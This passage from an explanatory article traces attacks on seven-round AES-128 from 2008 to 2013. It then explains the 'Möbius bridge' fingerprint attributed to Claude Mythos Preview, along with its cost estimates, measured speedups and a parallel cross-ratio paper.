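Using the smaller table requires more data, because right pairs are rare and the attacker cannot see the middle of the cipher to recognise them. The attacker again encrypts sets of 2^32 plaintexts that vary on one diagonal. Each set contains about 2^63 pairs. In a right pair, the ciphertexts agree in twelve particular bytes, so the attacker can discard every pair that fails this test. Only one pair in 2^96 passes. Of the pairs that pass, about one in 2^48 is a right pair, because the difference must also shrink from four bytes to one at two places the attacker cannot see.

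To expect one right pair, the attacker therefore needs 2^48 pairs that pass the test. Each set of plaintexts contains 2^−33 such pairs on average, so the attack needs 2^81 sets, or 2^113 chosen plaintexts, compared with 2^32 for the 2008 attack.

A table of 2^127 multisets still takes up 2^129 blocks of memory, twice the number of AES-128 keys. Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir stored only part of the table and repeated the attack more times to compensate, which balanced data, time and memory at 2^116 each.

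### The rival method

Nasr and Carlini wrongly describe Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir's attack as the first on seven-round AES-128 to take less time than exhaustive search. *New Impossible Differential Attacks on AES* (2008), by Lu and colleagues including Dunkelman and Keller, had already described an attack with a time of 2^117.2, which improved on older attacks of the same type. Strictly, even the attack from 2000 that needed almost the whole codebook was faster than exhaustive search, since Sun and colleagues list its time as 2^128 − 2^119. Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir were the first to make Demirci and Selçuk's method work against a 128-bit key.

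Their attack was not the fastest in its own year either. Mala, Dakhilalian and colleagues (2010), in *Improved Impossible Differential Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES-128*, made better use of redundancy in the AES-128 key schedule to reach 2^110.2. Rijmen was one of the paper's four authors. Derbez and colleagues give these figures for the attacks on seven-round AES-128:

| Attack | Method | Data | Time | Memory |
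|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (2008) | Impossible differentials | 2^112.2 | 2^117.2 | 2^112.2 |
| Mala and colleagues (2010) | Impossible differentials | 2^106.2 | 2^110.2 | 2^90.2 |
| Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir (2010) | Meet-in-the-middle | 2^116 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| Derbez and colleagues (2013) | Meet-in-the-middle | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 |

An impossible-differential attack finds the key by elimination. It relies on a pattern of differences between two messages that can never occur across four rounds, because tracing it forward and backward gives contradictory results in the middle. The attacker takes a pair of messages and guesses key bytes in the outer rounds. If a guess implies that the pair followed the impossible pattern, the guess must be wrong.

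Sun and colleagues describe a version that uses the pattern of Mala and colleagues. It has 2^112 possible guesses, and each suitable pair rules out about 2^44 of them. If no two pairs ruled out the same guess, 2^68 pairs would be enough. In practice, different pairs often rule out the same guesses, so the attacker collects about 2^72 pairs.

### From sixteen bytes to ten

The 2013 attack outperformed the earlier ones by shrinking the table again. In the 2010 attack, sixteen bytes determine each table entry, eight on each side of round four. On each side, four are actual bytes of the block and four describe a difference.

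Derbez and colleagues saw that the attacker does not have to choose these eight bytes independently. On the side nearer the plaintext, the four-byte difference begins as a difference in a single byte in round two. The attacker can use that single-byte difference and the four actual bytes that enter the S-boxes of round three to calculate the difference that comes out of those S-boxes. The same argument works backward on the other side. Each side needs only five bytes, one for a difference and four for actual values. From these ten bytes, the attacker can compute every difference entering and leaving the S-boxes of round four, look up the sixteen bytes in the middle, and recover all 24 bytes.

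Most of the entries in the 2010 table described situations that could never occur with a right pair. The new table leaves these out, so it has 2^80 entries instead of 2^127. It takes up 2^82 blocks, and Derbez and colleagues estimated that building it takes as much work as 2^84 encryptions.

The table was now small enough that memory was no longer the main problem. Checking all the candidate pairs takes only 2^75 time, but the attacker still needs 2^113 chosen plaintexts to find them. To reduce the data, Derbez and colleagues used another idea from the 2010 paper and let the pair differ in two bytes, rather than one, after the first round.

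This helps because the number of pairs in a set grows with the square of its size. The attacker now varies two diagonals of the plaintext at once, which gives sets of 2^64 plaintexts with about 2^127 pairs each. In each set, 2^31 pairs pass the test on the ciphertexts. The weaker condition after round one involves more bytes of the plaintext, so only one in 2^72 passing pairs is right, and the attacker needs 2^72 of them instead of 2^48. But 2^41 sets supply that many pairs, so the attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts in total, 256 times fewer than before.

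The second differing byte adds an eleventh byte to the description of each table entry. The table grows to 2^88 entries, which fill 2^90 blocks, and by the same estimate it takes about 2^92 encryptions to build. Checking 2^24 times as many pairs raises the time from 2^75 to 2^99.

Derbez and colleagues also described a version that needs only 2^97 chosen plaintexts. The two differing bytes after round one can be in several positions, as can the single byte at the other end of the pattern. An attacker who builds 256 tables to cover these positions can use pairs that the main version would throw away. This takes 256 times as much memory. The time stays the same because the attacker checks fewer pairs but looks each one up in more tables.

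### Thirteen years without a faster attack

The impossible-differential method remained attractive because it needs less memory. One later version uses 2^105 chosen plaintexts and only 2^74 blocks of memory. Leurent and Pernot found in *New Representations of the AES Key Schedule* that its time should be 2^113. The originally published time of 2^106.88 would have made it a close rival to the 2013 attack.

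They then reduced the method's time to 2^110.9, the 2021 figure listed earlier. They found that the AES-128 key schedule is equivalent to four separate calculations on 32 bits each, apart from some linear steps. Combining what the attacker has learned about the first and last round keys therefore takes less computation, so the attacker can stop eliminating guesses sooner and start with less data.

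Derbez and colleagues give the time of the 2013 attack as 2^99. Leurent and Pernot list it as 2^105, apparently because they include the encryption of the chosen plaintexts. By their count, the 2013 attack is about 60 times faster than their own, rather than nearly 4,000 times. They also list a later variant of the meet-in-the-middle attack that uses the same amount of data but cuts the memory from 2^90 to 2^81.

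None of this work reduced the 2^99. Derbez and Fouque used a computer to search the whole family of attacks based on Demirci and Selçuk's, which includes almost 2^16 variants of the basic attack. The search rediscovered the 2013 attacks and found better ones on eight rounds of AES-192 and AES-256, but nothing faster on seven rounds of AES-128.

This was good evidence that rearranging which bytes to guess and which to put in the table would not improve the attack much further. It was weaker evidence about what an attack could gain from the S-box. The search built on a tool that solves linear equations in bytes and their S-box outputs, treating x and S(x) as separate unknowns. These equations don't include the formula that connects x and S(x), so the search could not find a method that depends on it.

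### The inner loop

Repeating one calculation takes up almost all of the 2013 attack's running time. After collecting the data, the attacker has 2^72 candidate pairs, and about one of them is right. To test a pair, the attacker needs nine key bytes: four from the key added before round one, four from the last round key, and one from the round-six key.

For each pair, the attacker has to try only about 2^24 of the 2^72 possible values of the nine bytes. If the pair is right, its difference must shrink to a single byte in the relevant column after round one, and only about 2^8 of the 2^32 values for the first four key bytes make this happen. The same reasoning leaves about 2^8 values for the four bytes of the last round key. The attacker can find both sets of values directly, without trying the rest. The ninth byte can still take all 256 values, so there are 2^8 × 2^8 × 2^8 = 2^24 guesses for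 each pair.

For each guess, the attacker uses the first four key bytes to pick out the 256 plaintexts that belong with one message of the pair. The attacker then works backward from their ciphertexts through rounds seven and six to the single byte that left round five, forms the multiset of differences and looks it up. This takes five S-box lookups per ciphertext, or about as much work as eight full encryptions for all 256. With 2^72 pairs, 2^24 guesses per pair and 2^3 encryptions per guess, the total is 2^99 encryptions.

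A wrong guess matches one of the table's 2^88 entries with a probability below 2^−379, so false matches are not a concern. A match gives the attacker nine bytes of key material, which leaves 2^56 possible keys. Searching these is awkward because the nine bytes come from three different round keys, so Derbez and colleagues instead run the original 2008 attack for the other output bytes. This recovers the last two round keys in full, and it is very fast because the match has already revealed at least 20 of the 24 bytes that determine a table entry.

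The ninth byte adds a lot of work because the attacker can't use a pair to narrow it down. The attacker XORs the same byte into both messages just before reversing the S-box of round six, which leaves their difference unchanged. Using a multiset doesn't help, since changing this byte changes the 256 results themselves and not only their order. Kara's trick from 2008 would cancel the byte, but it would also put an extra byte back into the table. The 2013 attack therefore rebuilds the multiset 256 times for every choice of the other eight key bytes. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to avoid this repetition.

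## What did the model add to the 2013 attack?

Claude Mythos Preview found a way to search the table without guessing the ninth key byte. It designed a fingerprint that comes out the same whichever of its 256 values the byte has, so one lookup replaces 256. The number of guesses for each candidate pair falls from 2^24 to 2^16. (Some reports misprint the 256 values as 2^56.)

According to Anthropic, the model called the method a Möbius bridge. The new fingerprint takes more work to compute than a multiset, so the model also had to find several ways to speed it up.

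### Cancelling the key byte

After guessing eight key bytes, the attacker can undo round seven and most of round six, which gives them one byte for each of the 256 messages. The table describes the bytes that left round five, which differ from the attacker's bytes only by the S-box of round six and one unknown key byte, k. If a message's byte left round five as a, the attacker holds S(a) ⊕ k.

The table stores differences between bytes rather than the bytes themselves. One of the 256 messages, whose byte is s, serves as the reference. For each of the other 255 messages, the table stores d = s ⊕ a, where a is that message's byte.

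The attacker can easily get rid of k by XORing the reference message's byte with another message's byte:

(S(s) ⊕ k) ⊕ (S(a) ⊕ k) = S(s) ⊕ S(a)

But this is a difference between two S-box outputs, while the table holds differences between S-box inputs. If the S-box were random, the attacker could not convert one into the other without knowing s. This is why Kara's trick from 2008, which cancelled k in the same way, needed a larger table.

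Nasr and Carlini make the conversion using the formula for the AES S-box, S(t) = L(t^−1) ⊕ 63. The constant 63 appears in both outputs, so it cancels too. L is linear, so this leaves L(s^−1 ⊕ a^−1). L is also public and reversible, so the attacker can undo it and get s^−1 ⊕ a^−1, the difference between the two inverses.

Inverses in the field follow the same rule as ordinary fractions, where 1/2 − 1/3 = (3 − 2)/(2 × 3). So

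s^−1 ⊕ a^−1 = (s ⊕ a)/(s·a) = d/(s·(s ⊕ d))

The last step uses a = s ⊕ d. The attacker now takes the inverse of this value and calls the result g. Turning the fraction upside down gives s·(s ⊕ d)/d, which simplifies to

g = s^2·d^−1 ⊕ s

The attacker can compute g from the ciphertexts and the eight guessed key bytes, and gets d from the table. Only s is unknown, and it is the same for all 255 messages.

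Suppose the reference byte s is 53 and another message's byte a is 01, both in hexadecimal. The S-box turns them into ed and 7c. The attacker sees both with k added, and their XOR is ed ⊕ 7c = 91 for any k. Undoing L turns 91 into cb, whose inverse is 04, so g = 04. For the table, d = 53 ⊕ 01 = 52, whose inverse is 05. The square of 53 is b5, and b5 times 05 is 57. Then 57 ⊕ 53 = 04, the same value of g.

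Exchanging the unknown byte k for another unknown byte, s, helps the attacker because s has a much simpler effect. A wrong value of k changes each byte differently as it goes back through the S-box, whereas s multiplies every d^−1 by the same amount, s^2, and then adds the same amount, s. The attacker's 255 values and the inverses of the table's 255 differences are therefore the same collection, apart from one scaling and one shift.

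The method's name comes from this formula. A Möbius transformation divides one linear expression in a variable by another, and *An improved attack on 7-round AES* notes that g is a Möbius transformation of d. Using d^−1 instead of d leaves only the scaling and the shift.

### Comparing values in unknown units

If one list of numbers may have been scaled and shifted by unknown amounts, you can still check whether it matches another by comparing the ratios of the gaps between values. For example, to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, you multiply by 1.8 and add 32, so 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The gaps between neighbouring values are 10 and 20 in Celsius and 18 and 36 in Fahrenheit. Subtracting removes the 32, and dividing the second gap by the first removes the 1.8, so the ratio is 2 in both units.

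This also works for bytes. XORing two of the attacker's g values cancels the added s and leaves s^2 times the XOR of the two matching d^−1 values. Dividing this by another such XOR cancels s^2. The attacker can compute this ratio from the ciphertexts, and whoever builds the table can compute it from the differences.

The attacker doesn't know which values to put in the ratio. Since 2010, attacks of this type have avoided guessing the key byte that sets the order of the list, so the attacker's list and the table's list are in different, unknown orders. The attack could compute the ratio for every possible choice of two pairs in each list and compare the two full sets of results, but there are about 2^29 choices, far too many to work through for every guess.

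### Sums that don't depend on the order

Nasr and Carlini describe two fingerprints that solve this problem. One combines the differences between all pairs of values into a few sums, which are the same whatever order the values are in.

The fingerprint raises each difference to a power before adding it, because the plain XOR of all the differences is always zero. Each of the 255 values belongs to 254 pairs, an even number, so it cancels out. Let P₇ be the sum of the seventh powers of the differences between the attacker's values, and Q₇ the same sum for the table's inverses. Each of the attacker's differences is s^2 times the corresponding table difference, so P₇ = s^14·Q₇. Likewise, P₁₁ = s^22·Q₁₁ for eleventh powers.

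A suitable ratio removes s again. With ordinary numbers, if every difference becomes ten times larger, the sum of their squares grows by a factor of 100 and the sum of their fourth powers by 10,000, so the square of the first sum divided by the second stays the same. For the bytes, P₇^11 and P₁₁^7 both contain the factor s^154, so dividing one by the other gives a value without s. The table's sums give the same value.

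There are 15 useful powers, and they provide at most 14 independent ratios because one sum is needed to cancel the scaling. Doubling a power gives no new information, because in this field the square of a sum equals the sum of the squares. The fingerprint is twelve one-byte ratios. If a sum is zero, both sides skip it and use the next. They always skip the same sums, because multiplying by a power of s doesn't change whether a sum is zero, as long as s is nonzero.

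Twelve bytes is much shorter than a multiset, so false matches are no longer negligible. About one in 256 wrong guesses matches one of the table's 2^88 entries, so the whole attack produces about 2^80 false matches. The attacker needs a further check to reject them.

### Putting the values in a standard form

The final attack uses the other fingerprint, which is quicker to compute and can be longer. It converts both collections to a standard scale and position, after which they should be identical. Similarly, if you subtract the average from a set of temperatures and divide by their spread, you get the same results whether they were measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

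The attack first records each side's collection as a string of 256 bits, one for each possible byte value. A bit is 1 if its value occurs an odd number of times and 0 otherwise. The string doesn't depend on the order of the values, and scaling or shifting the values only rearranges the bits.

Each side then has to find the standard scale using only its own collection. Shifting all the values leaves P₇ unchanged, while multiplying them all by a byte c multiplies P₇ by c^7. Exactly one c makes P₇ equal to 1, and that c sets the scale. If P₇ is zero, both sides use another power.

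To fix the position, the attacker XORs all 255 values together, both when building the table and when looking up a string in it. Because 255 is odd, XORing every value with the same byte changes this total by that byte. XORing every value with the total therefore makes the new total zero. Both computations now give the same string, and its first 13 bytes are the fingerprint.

Nasr and Carlini show that P₇ follows from four running totals, so the attacker doesn't have to go through all the pairs to compute it. The totals are the XORs of the values themselves and of their third, fifth and seventh powers. The attacker can update all four, along with the 256-bit string, in one pass through the collection.

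Both fingerprints stay the same under all 65,280 combinations of scaling and shift. The attack needs only 255 of these, since the scaling is always the square of the shift. Covering the rest loses little information, because the standardised string can still take about 2^240 forms, and keeping 13 bytes of it lowers the rate of false matches to about one in 4,000 lookups.

### Two complications

The values of d^−1 depend on which message is the reference. Changing the reference shifts every d by a constant, but it doesn't shift their inverses by a constant, so the fingerprint changes. The two sides must therefore use the same reference, even though no information can pass between them.

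The attacker can use a member of the candidate pair as the reference message. Trying all 256 messages as references would add enough work to cancel the attack's reduction in work. Each table entry comes from a list of byte values that includes the actual contents of one message at several points in the cipher, and the differences in the entry are measured from that message. Apart from accidental matches, only the entry built from the reference message's own bytes can match.

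The S-box treats zero as its own inverse, so the formula for g fails when a message's byte leaving round five is zero or equals s. On average, this affects about two of the 255 messages. In one case the attacker gets 0 where the formula gives s, and in the other the attacker gets s where the formula gives 0.

Both fingerprints depend only on whether each value occurs an odd or even number of times, so two such errors cancel. The attack fails only when the number of errors is odd, which is about half the time. To cover those cases, both sides also compute a fingerprint after adding an extra zero to their collections. Scaling and shifting turn the table's extra zero into s, while the attacker's remains 0. This mismatch acts as one more error and makes the total even. The attacker looks up both fingerprints, and one of them matches.

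With the extra zero, each collection has 256 values. A shift no longer changes their XOR, because the shifting byte now cancels itself out. The standard form uses the sum of the cubes instead, which usually leaves two possible shifts. Each side computes the result for both shifts and keeps the smaller one. The power-sum fingerprint loses information, because some of its ratios become related to each other. Nasr and Carlini estimate that it then contains about 85 bits, while the attack needs about 91, which is one reason they chose the standard form.

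The attack still misses the right pair when s is zero, which happens one time in 256, because the scaling would then be zero. The attacker makes up for this by collecting 256/255 times as much data.

### Recovering the missing byte

The full key still depends on k, so the attacker has to find it eventually. A match in the table makes this easy.

Each entry stores enough information to rebuild its 255 differences, so the attacker now has both sides of the relation and can compute P₇ and Q₇. The equation P₇ = s^14·Q₇ has exactly one solution for s. If the match came from the collections with the extra zero, the attacker uses the sums for those collections instead. To check for a false match, the attacker applies the scaling and shift given by s to all the inverses from the table and compares the results with the g values, leaving out any that equal 0 or s. A false match almost never passes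 this check.

Once the attacker knows s, they compute S(s) and XOR it with the reference message's byte, S(s) ⊕ k, to get k. In the example above, s is 53 and S(s) is ed, so the attacker XORs ed ⊕ k with ed. The 2013 attack tried 256 values of k before every successful lookup, while the new one calculates k once, after the lookup succeeds.

The attacker then recovers the rest of the key as in the 2013 attack, by running the 2008 method at three more byte positions and guessing five key bytes at each.

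### Why the method removes only one byte

Removing a second key byte in the same way would divide the number of guesses by another 256. Nasr and Carlini argue that this is impossible. Only one S-box separates k from the bytes that the table describes, but the other unknowns (the eight guessed key bytes and the eleven bytes that define a table entry) all affect the comparison through at least one column-mixing step.

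If the attacker left out one byte of the last round key, for example, undoing the column mixing would combine one term distorted by the missing byte with three correct ones in each of the 256 results. No single scaling and shift would then relate the attacker's collection to the table's. This is a good reason to think that the Möbius bridge can't remove another byte, but some other fingerprint might.

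They also asked whether a fingerprint could use fewer than all 255 values, which would make it faster to compute, and proved that it can't if the attacker doesn't guess the byte that sets the order. Each possible value of that byte gives a different way of rearranging the attacker's list to match the table's. Applying these rearrangements one after another can put the 255 values in any order. A fingerprint that stays the same under each rearrangement must therefore stay the same for every order, so it can't depend on only some of the values, such as the first 16.

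Nasr and Carlini also describe a separate version of the attack that does guess that byte, which allows a shorter fingerprint. This version needs less data but many more tables. The attacker again guesses nine key bytes, but now knows the order of the list and can use simple ratios like the ones for temperatures. Fourteen values are enough for twelve ratios. The saving comes from a fingerprint that takes much less work to compute, not from guessing fewer key bytes.

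In this version, a single error caused by zero spoils the fingerprint, because the values are not summed and two errors cannot cancel. The chance that all fourteen values are good and s is not zero is about 89%. The attackers can raise it to 99% by storing sixteen values and accepting a match on the fourteen left after removing any two neighbouring values.

### The cross-ratio paper

*The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* improves the same 2013 attack with a closely related property of inversion. Zhenzhen Bao of Tsinghua University, Jian Guo and Eik List of Nanyang Technological University, and Haoyang Wang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote the paper. The Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post papers before peer review, received it on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement, and approved it on 3 August.

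The cross-ratio is an old idea from geometry. For four numbers w, x, y and z, one way to write it is

(w − x)(y − z) / ((w − y)(x − z))

For 1, 2, 3 and 6, this gives 3/8. Their reciprocals, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, also give 3/8, because taking reciprocals divides the top and bottom of the fraction by wxyz, which cancels. Adding a constant to all four numbers also leaves the fraction unchanged, because it depends only on their differences.

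The cross-ratio of four inputs to an inversion therefore equals that of the four outputs even when one key byte is added before the inversion and another after it, so an attacker can use the cross-ratio without knowing either byte. Bao and colleagues use this to compare the attacker's data with the table more efficiently, and they report using less time and memory in both the offline and online phases. Their abstract doesn't give figures for these reductions or mention Anthropic's work.

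Both methods use the same algebra. For the reference byte and three others, the ratio of two differences between the d^−1 values, with one value common to both differences, equals the cross-ratio of the four original bytes. The simple ratios in Nasr and Carlini's version with nine guessed bytes all have this form.

Bao and colleagues present two other techniques in the same paper. The first applies to groups of four inputs to the inversion that satisfy an extra linear condition. For these groups, the output differences almost always reveal the input differences, which leads to three-round distinguishers that need less data than earlier ones. The second follows 16 related plaintexts that split into four groups of four, and it gives a new four-round distinguisher that also needs less data. Bao and colleagues say that none of this threatens full AES.

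Anthropic published its attack one day before the archive received the cross-ratio paper, but that doesn't settle who had the idea first. The two groups probably worked independently, because one day is very little time to develop and write up three techniques. Nasr and Carlini don't cite the cross-ratio paper, and none of the six cryptographers they thank for comments on an early draft helped write it.

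The mathematics was available to both groups long before 2026. Cryptographers had discussed the cross-ratio in connection with AES's inversion by 2006. Bao and colleagues write that inversion's properties were well studied but that, surprisingly, nobody had examined their use in attacks that aren't purely algebraic. If Bao's group worked independently, human cryptographers would have improved the 2013 attack in the summer of 2026 even without Claude Mythos Preview.

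## How much faster is the new attack?

Anthropic's figure of 200 to 800 times comes from two estimates. The lower is for a fairly simple version of the attack, and the higher includes every shortcut the model found. Nasr and Carlini also timed the main operations on a real processor. By that measure, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published and about 115 times faster than a better-programmed version of it. The new attack needs as many chosen plaintexts as before.

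### From 2^99 to 2^89.3

The 2013 attack runs its inner loop 2^96 times. Each pass makes 1,280 S-box lookups, and one encryption makes 160, so each pass is equivalent to eight encryptions and the total is 2^99 encryptions.

The Möbius bridge removes one guessed byte, so the loop runs only 2^88 times. If each pass took as long as before, the total time would fall to 2^91. But each pass now has to compute a fingerprint, and computing the power sums the obvious way, by going through every pair of values for thirteen different powers, takes about 2^19 operations. That brings the total to 2^99.7, slightly slower than the 2013 attack. The new attack is faster only because the model also found faster ways to compute the fingerprint.

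In this table, each row adds one technique to those above it:

| Technique | Lookups per pass | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Power sums over every pair | about 2^19 | 2^99.7 |
| Stored table of powers | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| Changing one key byte at a time | 973 | 2^90.6 |
| Storing partly decrypted bytes | 540 | 2^89.75 |
| Standard form instead of power sums | 395 | 2^89.30 |
| Larger table for the standard form | 388 | 2^89.28 |

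The stored table of powers saves the most time. For each of the 256 byte values, it lists the 30 powers that the fingerprint needs, so the attacker can fetch them all with one lookup and XOR them into running totals. Each of the 255 values then takes six lookups: four to undo round seven, one to undo the linear map L and one to fetch the powers. Turning the totals into a fingerprint takes another 160 lookups. The time is 2^91.4, about 194 (2^7.6) times less than 2^99. That factor is the "200" in Anthropic's range.

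The next two techniques avoid repeating work. The candidates for the four guessed bytes of the last round key come in groups of about sixteen, because each byte usually has two possible values once the attacker has fixed the differences around its S-box. If the attacker goes through a group by changing one byte at a time, most steps need one new S-box lookup per ciphertext instead of four. The attacker can also store the partly decrypted bytes and reuse them for other groups, which brings the average below half a lookup.

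Finally, the standard-form fingerprint needs only 15 lookups at the end of each pass instead of 160, and a larger precomputed table reduces this to eight. This brings the time to 2^89.28, a speedup of 2^9.72, or about 844 times, which is where the "800" figure comes from.

Removing one byte can't make an attack more than 256 times faster, so part of the higher figure comes from the other savings. The 2013 attack could use similar savings. By Nasr and Carlini's count, the new attack is 256 times faster when both attacks use the same optimisations.

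### Whom the counting method favours

Nasr and Carlini took their counting method from the 2013 paper, in which Derbez and colleagues treated five S-box lookups as 1/32 of an encryption. Using the same conversion makes the two totals comparable. The choice of ten rounds for one encryption hardly matters, because using seven rounds, or 112 lookups, would raise both totals by half a bit.

The method counts lookups and ignores almost all other work. This makes attacks in general look faster than they are, because a real computer also spends time on column mixing and other arithmetic. On the other hand, a modern processor can put sixteen bytes through the S-box with one instruction, so counting sixteen separate lookups makes an attack look slower than it is.

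The count also favours the new attack in some ways. Fetching a row of 30 or 40 bytes counts the same as fetching one byte. Rearranging the 256 bits of the standard form is not counted, although it can take dozens of operations. The higher estimate also includes computing the partly decrypted bytes but not reading them back from storage. If reading them added one lookup per value, the time would be about 2^90, and the new attack would be about 510 times faster instead of 844.

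Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the method estimates the work in these later optimisations loosely, and they recommend the 2^91.4 figure to readers who distrust the details. That figure is the safer of the two because it relies much less on operations that the count leaves out.

### Is the speedup real?

Nobody can run either attack in full, so both estimates are calculations on paper. The speedup might shrink or disappear if someone worked out every detail of a complete program.

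Cryptographers have made mistakes of this kind before. For example, the time for a rival seven-round attack had to be corrected from 2^106.88 to 2^113. Aumasson expects language models to find more errors in the estimates for published attacks.

Models also make such errors. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, used AI agents to attack shortened versions of the hash function SHA-3 and hash functions built from AES. They report that models working only on paper often miscount how many free choices an attacker has, overlook special cases and leave out the work of repeating steps. They therefore have their agents start with versions weak enough to attack in practice.

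Nasr and Carlini could not do that for seven-round AES-128, but they could time the two operations that the attack repeats most, which are making a table entry in the offline phase and testing a candidate in the online phase. A candidate is one guess of eight key bytes for one pair. In the 2013 attack, testing a candidate means trying all 256 values of the ninth byte.

They measured the 2013 attack in two forms. The published form undoes round seven again for every value of the ninth byte, although the result is the same each time. The optimised form does it once per candidate, and it also builds the table with the new attack's shortcuts. The costs are in processor cycles, the ticks of the processor's clock:

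| | New attack | 2013 attack, optimised | 2013 attack, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table entry | 376 | 287 | 11,493 |
| One candidate | 649 | 117,141 | 371,236 |
| Whole attack | 2^98.0 | 2^104.84 | 2^106.50 |
| Gain of new attack | | 2^6.84 (about 115 times) | 2^8.50 (about 360 times) |

The totals come from multiplying the measured time per entry and per candidate by the number of each. Nasr and Carlini use 2^80 table entries for the 2013 attack, but with 2^105 plaintexts it needs 2^88, as they say elsewhere. The mistake makes little difference because testing candidates takes nearly all of the old attack's time. With the right number, the new attack is about 373 times faster than the published attack and still about 115 times faster than the optimised one.

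The 115-fold gain best measures the bridge's own contribution, because both programs use the same shortcuts for building the table and neither repeats the work on round seven. It is lower than 256 partly because the new fingerprint takes about 1.4 times as long to compute as a multiset, which alone would reduce the gain to 180. The rest of the difference comes from building the table, which takes over a third of the new attack's cycles but a negligible share of the old one's.

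The gain over the published attack is 360 times rather than 844 partly because the measured total includes building the table, while the 2^89.28 estimate covers only the online phase. For testing candidates alone, the measured gain is about 570 times.

The other main reason for the lower measured gain is that the timed program doesn't store and reuse the partly decrypted bytes, so it makes 1,538 lookups per fingerprint instead of the 388 assumed in the estimate. The processor partly makes up for this by taking only 0.42 cycles per lookup, compared with 0.95 in the published 2013 loop. This difference in speed raises the measured gain, although Nasr and Carlini list it as a reason the gain is lower.

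They also say that the counting method makes their attack look about 0.7 bits faster than it is, because a candidate takes 649 cycles but only 395 counted lookups. These two figures come from different programs. The program that took 649 cycles made 1,538 lookups, so the comparison doesn't show how fast the fully optimised attack would run.

When Nasr and Carlini alternated between the programs to cancel out changes in clock speed, testing a candidate was 277 times faster than in the optimised 2013 attack (range 224 to 341) and 689 times faster than in the published attack (range 510 to 777). These ratios are higher than those in the table, so they could have chosen figures more favourable to the new attack than 115 and 360.

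Converting cycles back into encryptions doesn't change the gains, because it divides the old and new attacks' totals by the same number. An ordinary software encryption took 195.7 cycles on the same machine, so the new attack takes as long as 2^90.4 encryptions. With the processor's built-in AES instructions, an encryption took only 5.63 cycles, so the same attack takes as long as 2^95.5 encryptions.

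The measurements remove most of the doubt about the speedup. They come from working code on real seven-round AES, and the new attack is still over 100 times faster than an improved version of its predecessor. The number of candidate pairs was calculated, not measured, but the new attack takes it directly from the old one, so an error in it would affect both. Nasr and Carlini also ran both attacks in full on a miniature cipher, where the new one recovered keys about 18 times faster than the optimised old one.

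They could not measure how long it would take to search a table of 2^90 blocks, and the lookup count doesn't include that time either. On a real machine, a search could take far longer than computing a fingerprint. But the new attack searches the table only about 2^89 times, twice for each candidate, while the old one searches it 2^96 times. Even if these searches took up nearly all of the running time, the new attack would still be about 128 times faster, provided each search took equally long in both attacks.

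### The data requirement

The attacker still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* notes that this was already the largest resource requirement and still is.

If we count the defender's work in encrypting those plaintexts, the old attack takes 2^105 + 2^99 encryptions and the new one takes 2^105 + 2^89.3, which is only about 1.5% less. Derbez and colleagues counted this work for the simpler attack in their paper, which has a time of 2^113, but not for the faster one, which has a time of 2^99.

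Researchers often compare attacks by the largest of their three costs, because an attacker has to meet all of them. By that measure, the main version of the new attack is no better than the 2013 attack. Nasr and Carlini say so themselves and describe a second version that balances the three costs:

| Attack | Data | Time | Memory | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, main version | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 | 2^105 |
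| New, main version | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | about 2^90 | 2^105 |
| 2013, balanced version | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 | 2^99 |
| New, balanced version | 2^96.1 | 2^96.3 | 2^96.1 | 2^96.3 |

All four have a success rate of about 63%. The attacker collects enough data to get one right pair on average, which gives a 1 − 1/e chance of getting at least one. Doubling the data and online work would raise the success rate to about 86%.

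### The balanced version

The balanced 2013 attack saves data by using 256 tables, each for right pairs that differ in particular byte positions. Time is its largest requirement, so a faster method can improve it.

The new balanced version uses 480 tables. Of these, 192 cover pairs that differ in two bytes after round one and one byte after round five, and 288 cover the reverse. The attacker requests one set of 2^96 plaintexts, which take every possible value on three diagonals of the grid and agree on the fourth. On average, this set contains 0.94 right pairs, and the attack can detect about 99% of them. Using about 7% more plaintexts brings the expected number of detectable right pairs to one.

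Storing all 480 tables would take too much memory, so the attacker collects the data first and computes fingerprints from it. The attacker then builds one table at a time, compares its entries with the stored fingerprints and throws the table away. Most of the memory holds the ciphertexts. But the attacker must rebuild every table for each new key, whereas the main version can reuse its table.

Building the tables is the slowest part, at 2^95.6. Computing fingerprints from the data takes 2^94.4, and sorting the ciphertexts to find candidate pairs takes 2^93.7. The short ordered fingerprint requires guessing a ninth key byte, but it makes each table entry much faster to compute.

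Nasr and Carlini checked how much of the gain comes from the fingerprint by calculating the attack's complexity in three ways for the same 480 tables. With the 2013 multisets, the largest complexity would be 2^99.2, no better than before. The standard-form fingerprint reduces it to 2^97.6, and the ordered one to 2^96.3. Rearranging the tables therefore doesn't improve the attack unless the attacker also uses the bridge.

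The new attack lowers the maximum complexity from 2^99 in 2013 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5. This assumes that a wrong guess matches each byte of a stored fingerprint with a probability of 1 in 256. Nasr and Carlini tested the assumption on real AES down to probabilities of 2^−62, but the attack relies on it down to 2^−96. A longer fingerprint makes the assumption unnecessary and raises the maximum complexity to 2^96.9, which is still about a quarter of the 2013 figure.

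The comparison also slightly understates the new attack's advantage, because the new attack's time includes building the tables and the 2013 figure of 2^99 doesn't. Derbez and colleagues' estimate for a single table implies that building all 256 would take about 2^100 encryptions, more than the rest of their balanced attack.

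## How did the model find the idea?

Many copies of Claude Mythos Preview worked on AES at once, reading and criticising one another's notes. According to Anthropic, they produced the attack in about a week, and the model use cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge gave them no mathematical ideas in the messages Anthropic published, but had to stop them from giving up.

Anthropic also released an account of the session in which the central idea first appeared. The agent in that session was looking for a new attack on six rounds, not seven. It found the idea, tested it and concluded that it led to no attack, but later agents developed it into one.

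### The scaffold

To do research, a language model needs a program, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tasks, lets it run code and saves the results. One Anthropic researcher built a scaffold in which the model could propose hypotheses about AES and test them with experiments.

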